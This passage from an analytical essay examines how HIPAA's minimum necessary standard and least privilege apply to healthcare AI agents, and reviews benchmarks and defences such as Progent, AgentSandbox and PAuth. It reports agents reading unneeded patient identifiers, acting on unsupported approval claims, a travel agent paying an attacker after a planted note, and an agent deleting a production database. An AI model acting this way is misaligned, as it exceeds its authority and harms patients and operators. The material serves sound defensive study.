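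The session record that Parkinson and colleagues propose would cover the hospital's three agents if they all worked within one session, but it cannot cover data sent to another organization's agent. Once the hospital sends a chart extract to the insurer's agent, the hospital's limits no longer apply to the extract.

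## Whether the health privacy standard carries over to agents

Once a chart extract reaches the insurer's agent, the hospital's permissions no longer control it, but HIPAA still applies because it also binds the insurer. A limit that follows information between organisations would be useful for agents, which is one reason to borrow from the law.

### The case for the analogy

Hospital staff and AI agents both need access to records that nobody can name in advance, and both open records many times a day without anyone approving each access. NCVHS's *Recommendation on the HIPAA Minimum Necessary Standard* (2016) supports keeping the standard partly because it protects patients when nobody has to ask for their authorization. A person who delegates a task to an agent likewise stops approving the individual steps, so something besides consent has to limit them.

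The standard is also flexible. Witnesses told the committee that basing it on reasonableness was a strength because hospitals face such varied situations. A rule of reasonable efforts accepts a good approximation, whereas an engineer who takes least privilege literally has to find the exact permissions for every task and may well give up.

Lawyers already apply the standard to AI tools. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), the law firm Holland & Hart's advice to healthcare providers, warns that pasting an entire record into a chatbot to draft one letter probably discloses more than the task needs. Regulators have said less. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that no published guidance covered the security of autonomous agents in healthcare as of March. In April, NCVHS recommended that HHS request more information on AI. Tovino's primer, *Artificial Intelligence and the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2025),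 argues that major provisions of HIPAA's rules need clarification or amendment, but it covers AI tools in general rather than agents specifically.

The closest academic work, *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026), tests whether medical agents look up patient identifiers they do not need. It acknowledges that the law does not require a hospital to justify each tool call, and presents justifying each call as a stricter rule an institution may choose to impose. A hospital that judges every call by its necessity is therefore applying HIPAA's principle more strictly than HIPAA requires.

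Whether the idea works for agents depends on four premises that hold fairly well for hospital staff:

- People know the purpose of an access beforehand.
- A policy can list what that purpose needs by role and category.
- Duty and the threat of sanctions bind whoever has access, so policies, training and audits can do much of the work.
- The harm comes from someone seeing information or passing it on.

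### Knowing the purpose beforehand

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which discusses the data rules in the European Union's AI Act, goes further and argues that an agent may have no single original purpose to which later processing can be tied. NCVHS described a similar difficulty before agents existed. It traced the standard to studies whose investigators knew what they were looking for, and noted that when researchers search a large dataset for unexpected correlations, the minimum may be "as much data as can be obtained". A doctor who asks an agent to look for anything unusual in a chart is giving it a similar task.

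This objection confuses the purpose of the task with the information needed to carry it out. The clerk's request settles the purpose, which is to get one patient's scan approved for payment. The agent doesn't yet know which notes will show that the scan is warranted, but a human clerk wouldn't know that before looking either.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues instead that an agent's purpose is bounded by its developer's standing instructions and the tools it can call, so if it reads too much, the developer failed to set proper controls. The paper is right about who is responsible, but it makes the agent's purpose as broad as its tools. The hospital agent's purpose would then include everything its five tools can do, so the standard would not limit how it uses them.

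*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers a better reply. Companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", and HIPAA's category of payment covers much more than one MRI. By contrast, an agent receives a specific request each time, and a developer can tie the limit to that request. On this point, agents may suit the standard better than the organisations it was written for.

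*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate limiting which tools the agent may use. A hospital agent, for example, would lose its messaging tool while it summarised a chart. However, the certificate applies to the action and does not prove that every later use of the returned data fits the purpose.

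Later uses matter because agents keep information. Suppose the agent summarises a chart for the doctor in the morning, remembers the summary, and uses it in the afternoon to fill in the MRI request. Information it read for treatment then reaches an insurer without a new read that anyone could check. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the link between data and purpose weakens as an agent's memory grows, and that much of the agent's usefulness comes from that memory. The hospital can know the purpose of each task, but it has to keep information from one task out of the others, which will make the agent somewhat less helpful.

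### Listing needs by role and category

A hospital can write an access policy for billing clerks because their job is limited. An AI agent may work for a clerk one hour and a doctor the next, so a single role covering both jobs would give it too much access. The hospital can instead assign the agent a role for each task, so that when it works for a clerk, it can access only the categories of information a clerk can.

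Limiting access by category of information is harder. Much of a chart is free text, and *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (2025) argues that traditional access controls protect parts of it poorly. The orthopaedic note that explains why a patient needs an MRI may also mention that she drinks heavily. Staff would black out the irrelevant lines in a paper record, but healthcare organisations told the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation, that they have difficulty separating data in electronic records this way.

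Withholding a category of data also does not stop an agent from inferring it. If a hospital hides a patient's HIV diagnosis but leaves the prescriptions visible, an agent can infer the diagnosis from them. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes this sort of inference among seven kinds of excess access. Its example is an agent that retrieves someone's individual purchases without needing them and infers a pregnancy.

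Hospitals have not listed very thoroughly what information people need, either. NCVHS cites a survey of 306 acute care hospitals and health systems in which fewer than a third had a working definition of the minimum necessary or standard protocols for disclosures. Lists written for agents can therefore be compared fairly only with the incomplete ones that hospitals have for people.

Agents make the listing easier in one respect, because software can request only the fields it needs every time, while a person viewing a chart can hardly avoid seeing the rest. In one *PrivacyPeek* case, an agent needs a patient's glucose and HbA1c, two measures of blood sugar. It can request just those two fields or every field, which also returns the patient's national identity number and home address.

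Zhang and colleagues ran ten agents on 1,182 cases that involved no attacker and could all be completed without excess data. All ten agents took excess data anyway, in 7% of cases for the smallest model and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. The more capable models generally took more. The researchers conclude that in a real workflow, the workflow's owner should set the limit with a data steward or privacy reviewer, rather than leaving it to the agent. That works for structured fields, but for free text the hospital needs either a person or an automated estimate to identify which passages matter.

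### Duty, sanctions and audit

A nurse knows she can lose her job for reading a neighbour's chart, but an AI model has no job or licence to lose. The hospital can put its privacy policy into the agent's instructions, which is roughly equivalent to training staff, but models follow such policies unevenly.

Lee and colleagues tested this in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patients. The agent had a tool for laboratory results, a tool for other clinical information, and a restricted tool that returned identifiers such as names and social security numbers. Five of the nine tasks, including staging kidney disease, needed no identifiers. The researchers varied how the user phrased the request and what privacy instructions the agent received, up to an institutional policy modelled on the minimum necessary standard.

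Under the full policy, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus still looked up identifiers unnecessarily in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. When the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved all tool calls, the first three models made unnecessary lookups in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. These figures are averages over three settings, from no policy to the full one. In the setting that told it to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required.

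Instructions helped less in the *PrivacyPeek* tests, where a privacy directive in the prompt reduced the share of cases with excess access from 21% to 12% for GPT-5.1 and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are older than the two that did best in Lee and colleagues' tests, so models may be getting better at following a privacy policy, though the tests differ too much to be sure. Neither study planted hostile instructions in the data the agents read, and hospitals should worry most about that case.

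Audits need to change as well. Under the full policy, between 48% and 93% of the unnecessary lookups by the three weaker models left no identifier in the final answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. A hospital can log every tool call an agent makes, along with the task and purpose, as the researchers recommend. It would then know more about why an agent opened a chart than it usually knows about why a nurse did.

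The best defence of the premise is that HIPAA binds the hospital and the company that runs the agent, so it doesn't rely on the agent's sense of duty. Holland & Hart put the civil penalties at up to $50,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, and both organisations can respond to that threat by changing the agent's permissions. A sense of duty didn't always make people comply either. NCVHS reports that complaints about the minimum necessary standard were among the top five issues HHS investigated between 2003 and 2013.

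Fining a hospital does not restrain its agent in the middle of a task. Conscience or fear of dismissal may restrain a nurse at that moment, but an agent needs a technical control. Lee and colleagues tested one such control, in which a second check must approve each lookup before it runs. They used 5,188 lookups proposed by DeepSeek V4 Pro, of which 1,356 were unnecessary. When the same model reviewed its own proposals, it approved 12 unnecessary lookups and blocked 48 necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 approved no unnecessary lookups and blocked 22 necessary ones. Both reviewers had the rule the researchers had used to decide which lookups were necessary, so the experiment shows that a model can apply a clear criterion. It does not show whether a model can work out that criterion itself.

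Of the standard's premises, the one that most clearly fails for agents is that policy and training can enforce it. A hospital that applies the standard to agents cannot rely on either, as it does with staff.

### Harm beyond disclosure

The PocketOS agent disclosed nothing when it deleted the company's production database, so even a perfect minimum necessary policy would not have stopped it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel assistant that reads a planted note in its flight search results and pays $500 to an attacker. The hospital agent could do worse by writing a wrong dose into a chart. The standard's only defence is that it was always just one part of HIPAA, whose separate Security Rule covers the integrity of electronic records.

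An objection from the other side is that a model's reading harms nobody, because a model that loses its context at the end of a task will remember nothing to gossip about, as a nurse might. The objection has some merit and might justify treating an unneeded read in a sealed session as less serious than a colleague reading a record out of curiosity.

The information can turn up in the agent's next message as long as it remains in the context. After each task, *PrivacyPeek* disabled the agent's tools and asked it a follow-up question aimed at a protected fact. Claude Sonnet 4 had taken excess data and then revealed such a fact in 46% of all cases, and GPT-5.1 in 16%. The questions were a stress test, and the results do not show how often anyone would ask them in practice. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the hospital has also disclosed the chart to that company by the time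 the model reads it.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* states that an agent's actions can disclose information even when the agent transmits no sensitive data. If the agent books a patient into an oncology clinic, anyone who can see the calendar can guess the diagnosis. A rule that covers only the fields the agent read or sent would miss this disclosure.

### What each principle adds

Least privilege and the minimum necessary standard overlap, but each covers things the other leaves out.

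| | Least privilege | Minimum necessary standard |
|---|---|---|
| Resources covered | Any, including files, accounts and payments | Protected health information |
| Operations covered | All, including deleting and paying | Using, disclosing and requesting information |
| Role of purpose | Matters only through the job it defines | Sets the limit directly |
| Amount of data | Limited only if someone divides the resource finely enough | Limited, even within one record |
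| Requests to others | Limits whether the agent can send one | Limits what the request may ask for |
| After data leaves | No limit on the recipient | Recipients that HIPAA covers have their own duty |

The MRI task shows the difference over amount. If the hospital treats each chart as one resource, an agent with read access to the right patient's chart has the least privilege for its task, but it can still read thirty years of notes. The hospital could divide the chart into smaller resources, but the principle of least privilege doesn't determine how small they should be. The legal standard requires the hospital to decide how much of the chart the agent reads. Amounts also add up across tasks. An agent that may open any chart with a pending request could open 500 in a night without exceeding its permissions.

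Whether an access is appropriate can depend on its purpose, even when the permissions are identical. A doctor may read a chart to treat the patient but not out of curiosity, and both reads look the same in the record system.

The limit on requests has no real counterpart in computer security. Suppose the agent writes to another hospital for old scans to support the MRI request, but asks for the patient's entire record. The agent has used only its permission to send a message, yet asking for the entire record is excessive under HIPAA because the purpose is payment. The request would be exempt if the patient's doctor needed the same record for treatment.

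A workable rule for agents needs both principles. For each task, the hospital would allow only the operations the task requires. If an operation reads, sends or requests information, the hospital would also limit that information to the amount the purpose requires.

### Which legal devices transfer

HIPAA's division between routine and non-routine disclosures carries over well to agents. The hospital can write a protocol for MRI requests, turn it into a fixed set of permissions, and send anything outside it to a person. But the application has to select the protocol, for instance based on the clerk pressing the button for imaging requests. If the model selects it, a sentence planted in an insurer's message might cause it to treat sending the whole chart as routine.

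Protocols are a burden to write. A witness warned NCVHS that organisations could end up "drowning in a sea of standard protocols", and the committee instead recommended a list of criteria, a procedure for applying them and proper oversight. When a protocol is missing, staff often use their own judgment, but an agent's task either stops until a person steps in or continues on the model's judgment. Hospitals will therefore probably need more protocols for agents than they have managed to write for staff.

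The written justification for using a whole record carries over to agents only if a person writes it. A model can produce a plausible reason for reading anything, so requiring an agent to justify itself does almost nothing to limit what it reads, although an auditor might find the justification useful later. HHS's alternative, a policy that documents which purposes need the entire record, works much better because the hospital writes it before any task begins and the record system can enforce it. The policy would list chart summaries for treating doctors but not MRI requests. The hospital would still have to decide what counts as adequate, which was unclear enough in 2016 that NCVHS asked HHS for examples.

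HIPAA's reasonable reliance rule carries over poorly to agents. The rule lets the hospital rely on an insurer's request because the insurer has its own minimum necessary duty and knows what its reviewers need. If the insurer's agent requests the full chart and states that this is the minimum necessary, the hospital could argue that it relied on the insurer, which is on HIPAA's list of requesters even though models are not. That reliance would probably not be reasonable in every case, because the hospital cannot tell whether anyone at the insurer decided to ask for the full chart, and agents have a record of taking more than they need.

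Reliance was controversial even between people. NCVHS recounts that privacy advocates and clinicians objected to letting holders of records defer to public health officials. The HITECH Act of 2009 made the holder responsible for determining the minimum, but HHS kept the reliance provision for public officials.

For the MRI, the hospital could rely on a list of required documents that people at the insurer have approved, and treat any request beyond that list as non-routine. The hospital should be at least as strict with its own agent. Three of the five models that Lee and colleagues tested often acted on an unsupported claim of approval, so the record system should check for the approval somewhere the agent cannot write, rather than rely on the agent's claim that someone approved the access.

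### Whether reading a whole chart breaks the law

An agent does not necessarily break HIPAA when it reads a whole chart, though some commentators hold that it always does. Techyon's *The Compliance Paradox*, an article on a technology website, says in its subtitle that full-record access by agents is a violation, but its text says only that it may be.

The claim leaves out role-based policies. The standard covers internal uses for treatment, but a hospital's policy may give treating staff access to entire records, as HHS confirms in a published answer on whether the standard hinders good care. Holland & Hart describe the standard as applying to purposes other than treatment, which slightly overstates a hospital's freedom, because it still needs a policy that allows this access.

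An agent that reads the whole chart to summarise it for the treating doctor can therefore comply. It is less clear how the provision on internal access applies, because it refers to persons in the workforce and an agent is not a person. *Caging the Agents* notes that the Security Rule, by contrast, refers to authorized "persons or software programs". The sensible reading is probably that the agent may access only what the doctor it serves may access, but a hospital would do well to write that into its policy.

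The claim is much closer to the truth for the MRI request. The purpose is payment, so reading or sending the whole chart needs a specific justification, and it is hard to think of one for an ordinary scan. The violation would still come from the missing justification, and a clerk who did the same by hand would commit it too. NCVHS found that some organisations already sent entire records to insurers and let the insurers pick out what they needed.

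Other rules still apply when an agent uses records for treatment. Holland & Hart point out that the hospital needs a business associate agreement with an outside AI vendor before the vendor receives any records. Psychotherapy notes, which therapists keep separately from the medical record, generally require the patient's specific authorization even for treatment, and a separate federal rule protects many addiction treatment records. A permission to read "everything" about a patient should exclude these notes and protected records unless someone has checked that the agent may have them.

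### AWS's mapping

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has published a design for healthcare agents that maps HIPAA's requirements to particular controls. Its example is also an MRI request, from the side of the organisation that decides whether to approve it. A caseworker asks an agent to evaluate a request for a scan of a patient's lower back. Without controls, the agent's eligibility tool returns the member's full record, including the social security number and claims history. Also without controls, a stray case note brings in another patient's data, and the agent submits a decision on its own.

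The design has 16 controls, and AWS links the minimum necessary standard mainly to limits at three levels. At the tool level, a policy outside the model allows the agent to call the eligibility tool but not the billing tool. At the field level, the eligibility tool returns only the coverage status and the insurance network. At the record level, each tool checks the caseworker's own identity token before it releases a member's record, so the agent cannot use broader access of its own. AWS also links the standard to limits on memory, including separate storage for each session and deletion after 30 days.

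These limits are sensibly placed because none depends on how the model behaves. The design also goes beyond the legal standard by restricting actions. When the agent proposes to deny the scan because the patient has not yet had six weeks of other treatment, the caseworker must approve the decision before the system proceeds.

The design enforces a decision about what is necessary but offers little help in making one. The eligibility check is relatively easy, since somebody can decide once that two fields are enough. Treatment history is harder because someone has to pick the relevant parts from a long chart of free-text notes, and categories don't work for that. In the example, the caseworker does this outside the controls when the agent finds that it needs the history.

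One part of the mapping looks mistaken. AWS has the user approve the agent's actions and describes the log of these approvals as the evidence that section 164.508 requires, but that section is about written authorization by the patient. A caseworker's approval may be good practice, but it would not meet that requirement. AWS sells the services in the design and reports no test of how much unnecessary access they prevent, so hospitals should treat the design as a vendor's proposal.

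### Contextual integrity as a rival standard

Much research on agents and privacy starts from a different theory, contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard framework. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. *Privacy Conductor* lists five parameters of each flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared). A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of its context.

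The hospital can appropriately send a patient's orthopaedic notes to her insurer for a payment decision, but not to her employer, however little the agent sends and however useful the notes would be. The minimum necessary standard cannot explain this difference by itself, because it takes the purpose as given, and other parts of HIPAA determine which purposes are allowed. Conversely, a summary that mentions a childhood illness may tell the doctor more than she needs to know without violating any norm between doctor and patient.

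Applying the theory requires someone to state the norms, which is why *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls it "a distant ideal". Laws do not always match the norms people live by, and surveys of individual preferences may miss the collective side of privacy. *Say Something Else* (2026) adds that people often disagree about what counts as a violation. It proposes that an agent consider how much information is sufficient for the goal of a message, which is close to the minimum necessary principle.

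A hospital has an easier time than most, because legislation has already settled many of its norms. *Privacy Conductor* describes research that expresses norms from legislation in formal logic. The hospital could use contextual integrity to decide which flows of information to allow, and the minimum necessary standard to decide how much information may pass in each. It would need the standard when the insurer asks for the patient's entire chart. That request has the same patient, sender, recipient and terms as the acceptable request for one visit's notes, and unless the hospital defines its types of information very finely, only the amount is different.

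## Deciding what a task needs

To judge whether an insurer's request for a whole chart is excessive, somebody has to work out what its decision requires. For an agent's task, a person can work out the requirements before any task arrives, a model can do so when it reads the clerk's request, and software can sometimes derive them from the structure of the permissions or the wording of the task. A wrong estimate leaves the agent without permissions it needs, with permissions it doesn't need, or both.

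### Policies written by an owner

The organisation that runs an agent can set the limits itself. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) suggest giving an agent a role that fixes which kinds of action it may ever take, as hospitals do with staff. The organisation knows the law and which records are sensitive, but it has to define the role without seeing the task, so the role will be too broad for most tasks.

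Owners can also write much finer rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a patient number. Software outside the model checks every call against the rules. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason and can try something else, but an owner can have the system stop the agent or ask the user instead.

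Careful handwritten rules can work very well. On ASB, a benchmark of attacks on ten kinds of agent, Shi and colleagues' handwritten rules stopped every attack, while model-written rules let 3.9% succeed. The researchers probably benefited from knowing which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing such rules by hand is error-prone, and no hospital could write them for every request a clerk might type.

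### Policies a model derives from the request

Progent can therefore have a model write a policy for each task, on top of the owner's fixed rules. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads anything, the policy model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an initial policy.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so text planted in the result cannot affect this decision.
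3. If a change might be needed, the model writes a new policy with the result in view.
4. A solver, which is software that checks logical conditions exactly, compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the old policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the new policy P′ allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows nothing extra and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

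The solver is needed because the third step exposes the policy model to whatever an attacker has planted. A hostile email might lead the model to add a tool for sending mail, but the solver will detect that the new policy allows more than the old one. *Extending the Formalism* warned in March 2026 that Progent's updates might loosen its limits when a tool result contained hostile text. The solver prevents this only if whoever approves the expansions reviews them carefully.

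Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, with hostile instructions planted in the data. With a simulated user who approved every expansion, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. The initial policy alone, with no updates, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, which suggests that a user's request often contains enough information to set useful limits.

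We can learn less from these results about how much an agent reads. In the AgentDojo test, the researchers let agents use non-sensitive read-only tools freely in every task, because agents need them for planning. Progent mostly stopped agents from doing harmful things. A hospital would have to restrict reading as well, and could expect more tasks to stall.

In their paper on security principles, Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a design that limits what the agent knows. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile. For each task, a data minimiser selects the facts it classes as essential and passes them to a temporary agent, which the system discards afterwards. The system adjusts its sharing policy after tasks finish, using a score that rewards both privacy and task success. If a disclosure looks unjustified, the minimiser withholds the information, and the agent can ask the user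 for a reason to release it.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentSandbox reduced the average attack success rate across the four kinds of task from about 44% to 4.3%. When there were no attacks, agents completed 82.0% of tasks with the defence and 83.8% without it. The losses were larger for office tasks, where completion fell from 77.5% to 70%, and for banking tasks under attack, where it fell from 78.5% to 67.4%. Learning from outcomes also seems a poor fit for a hospital, where a policy that is still learning might withhold information about an allergy or disclose a diagnosis.

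Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a model starts by picking the tools a task needs and removing the others. With this defence, 8.9% of attacks succeeded and agents completed only 71.2% of tasks. Removing whole tools often restricts an agent too much, but the tools that remain still need limits on their arguments.

Developers have to choose when to estimate the authority a task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that makes this forecast before the agent reads any of the code, then limits the agent and its sub-agents to it. Text planted in the code can't influence such an early forecast, but the forecast also relies on the least information about the task.

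### The MRI request under Progent

Suppose a clerk asks the hospital's agent to request approval for the knee MRI ordered for patient 4471. For agents that work for billing staff, the hospital has already written two rules of its own, which forbid writing to charts and forbid reading a chart whole. The policy model sees the request and the five tools, and the hospital has sensibly added its protocol listing what insurers receive for a scan. Once the agent has looked up the patient's coverage, the combined policy might look like this, in a simplified version of Progent's notation:

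```
forbid write_chart    always
forbid read_chart     when section == "all"
allow  find_patient   when id == 4471
allow  read_coverage  when patient == 4471
allow  read_chart     when patient == 4471 and section in
                      ["imaging orders", "diagnoses",
                       "earlier imaging", "treatments tried"]
allow  send_message   when recipient == "Lakeside Health"
```

The clerk did not name the insurer, so the initial policy had to allow messages either to every insurer or to none. If it allowed every insurer, the policy model could narrow the rule to Lakeside Health after the coverage lookup, and the solver would accept the change without human approval. If it allowed none, adding Lakeside would count as an expansion, which the clerk would have to approve. The second option is safer but requires that extra decision.

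If the insurer then asks for the notes of the last orthopaedic visit, a member of staff reviews the request, because adding notes outside the four permitted sections is an expansion. If the insurer asks for the entire chart, the hospital's own rule forbids adding it, and neither the policy model nor a clerk can override that rule. The Privacy Rule makes a similar distinction between the two requests.

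The policy's weakness is that it fixes who receives the message but lets the agent include every line of the four sections, relevant or not. Progent's rules can search text for patterns, but no pattern will reliably separate useful sentences in a doctor's note from irrelevant ones. The hospital would need smaller sections or a person to read the message before it is sent. It should also keep supplying the protocol, because without it the policy would be based on a guess about what insurers want.

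### Permission hierarchies

A policy cannot be narrower than the permissions a service offers, and these often overlap. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope, another system for limiting agents, ranks permissions by which OAuth scopes contain others. If a scope for reading all calendars contains a scope for reading one calendar, the single-calendar scope is the lesser privilege.

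Containment does not settle every choice, so MiniScope assigns costs to permissions and uses an integer program, a method of optimising over whole-number choices, to find the cheapest set. A basic program of this kind would be:

minimise Σ cₛxₛ, subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 over the scopes that cover call t, for every call t the task needs.

Here cₛ is the weight assigned to scope s, and xₛ is 1 if the agent receives that scope and 0 otherwise. The service's developers have decided what the scopes are, and whoever sets the weights has decided which scopes are worse to grant, both without seeing the task. In this basic form, the program also takes the list of needed calls as given, so that list, which is the harder part of the estimate, has to come from somewhere else.

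Suppose the hospital's record system offers one scope for a single patient's whole chart and another for every patient's imaging orders. Either would let the agent read the order for the MRI, and neither contains the other. Which one is the minimum depends on whether thirty years of one patient's notes are more sensitive than a list of everybody's scans. *Incomparable Minima* observes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its program has a unique answer. A hospital would want a third scope, for one patient's imaging orders. If the record system doesn't offer it, the program will return a scope that is too broad, even though it optimises correctly.

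### Narrowing at each step

The tools an agent needs change during a task, so some methods decide which tools to allow at each step. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that calculates a total and then emails it. The agent should have only the calculator in the first step, so that planted text cannot make it send an email during that step. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgenTRIM that also restricts the tools an agent sees at each step.

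Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a design in which one model reads the request, plans the whole task, and decides which tool each step needs before any outside content comes in. Another component then carries out the plan. If the plan is wrong, the task fails unless the agent can plan again, and by then it may have read something an attacker wrote.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, calculate the tools for each step with a method they call risk-aware causal gating. For each tool, a developer writes down what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also has a condition that must hold before the agent sees it. Sending an email, for instance, requires a confirmed recipient. At every step, software searches for the sequence of tools π that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

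score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ rᵢ

Each tool i in the sequence has an ordinary cost cᵢ and a risk rᵢ of 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 4 (high). The operator chooses λ, which sets how strongly the search avoids risk. The agent sees only the next tool in the sequence, and a risky tool appears only if its condition holds. Otherwise, the software offers a tool that can establish the condition, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can do this, the software escalates to a person.

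The researchers ran 240 attacks on 80 tasks. Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all the tools, and 25% succeeded when the software planned a sequence without regard to risk. With λ set to 2, no attack succeeded and the agent completed every task. Seven commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4, gave the same results as the simple test program, which obeyed any planted instruction it could.

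Setting λ too low made the agent less useful without exposing it to more attacks. At λ = 0.5, the search kept selecting a risky shortcut, and the agent got stuck when the condition on the risky tool failed. Half of the tasks that required a risky tool failed this way.

Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote all the tasks and attacks themselves, and the 25% figure is just the proportion of tasks they built with a dangerous shortcut. Their method also assumes that attackers cannot fake the conditions. When they let planted text fake them, the attack success rate rose back to 25%. In the hospital, evidence that Lakeside insures the patient would have to come from the coverage records, since anybody can sign a message "Lakeside Health".

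### Limits taken from the wording of a task

The most exact method derives the permitted calls from the user's own words. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system in which each service independently determines which calls a task implies. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from a Chase account.

The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it. A model at Chase translates the request into a short program, and ordinary software extracts the part that determines the transfer, which the researchers call a slice. This slice permits one transfer to Citi, for the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase will accept a $100 payment to Citi but will ask the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone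 else.

The translating model sees the request and the tool descriptions but no outside content, which protects it from planted instructions. If its slice is too narrow, the user gets an unnecessary question. A mistaken slice would let an attack through only if it happened to match the attacker's amount and recipient, which Sharma and colleagues consider extremely unlikely.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls and referred them to the user. In their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without any question to the user. The other 29 were vague or pointed to details kept elsewhere. After the researchers reworded those 29, all 100 ran.

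Whoever reworded the tasks decided much of what was necessary. One of the original tasks asks the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack, and the reworded version names two channels. PAuth can enforce that choice exactly once someone has made it. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that an agent read its interpretation back to the user to confirm.

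The MRI request has the same difficulty, because no formula can pick out the parts of a chart that show a scan is warranted. PAuth represents such a judgment with a placeholder that matches no actual value, so the system would ask the clerk about the attached notes. This seems good, since the notes are what a person most needs to check. But every service involved also receives the full text of the request, so if the clerk typed in the patient's diagnosis, the hospital would have to justify sending that text too.

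### Data minimisation by agents

An agent might also limit itself. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tests whether web agents practise data minimisation, defined as using potentially sensitive information only when a task needs it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude all tended to use sensitive information unnecessarily, even without an attacker prompting them. Instructions in the prompt reduced the leaks. The benchmark has agents carry out whole tasks on simulated sites, which Zharmagambetov found more realistic than asking models questions about privacy. A model may correctly say that a detail should stay private and then paste it into a form. The models tested are old, but *PrivacyPeek* found the same behaviour in newer ones.

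*ToolMinimize* (2026) presents software that rewrites an agent's tool calls to remove unneeded sensitive data. Its 90 test scenarios label the data each call needs, following a written rubric. The researchers ran them on simulated models that overshare by fixed rules, so the test can measure how well the filter works but not how often real agents overshare. Trimming data can also have a side effect. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that agents short of information look for it in sources they aren't authorized to use.

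### Choosing among sufficient tools

Policies usually leave an agent some choice of tools, and the agent may pick one that is more powerful than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measures this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than the task requires, for example because they use administrator access, skip a safety check or expose extra data.

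To make sure the ordinary tools were sufficient, the researchers had two models judge every tool and then had people review the scenarios. They discarded cases where it was unclear which tools had more privilege. Discarding them makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out choices like the one between the two hospital scopes.

The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools always work the first time. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

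Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The rates varied with the type of task and the type of excess:

| Model | Healthcare tasks (%) | Infrastructure tasks (%) | Excess data exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.5 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 14.3 | 10.1 |
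| GLM-5 | 3.1 | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.4 | 19.6 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.2 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33.8 | 42.9 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 33.8 | 46.4 | 38.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.9 | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 64.3 | 54.5 |

The last column covers scenarios in any field where the powerful tools reveal more data than the task needs, so it comes closest to the minimum necessary standard. Most models were more careful in healthcare than in infrastructure work such as fixing servers. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned to be cautious about medical matters, and that administrator tools look like a normal response to a broken server.

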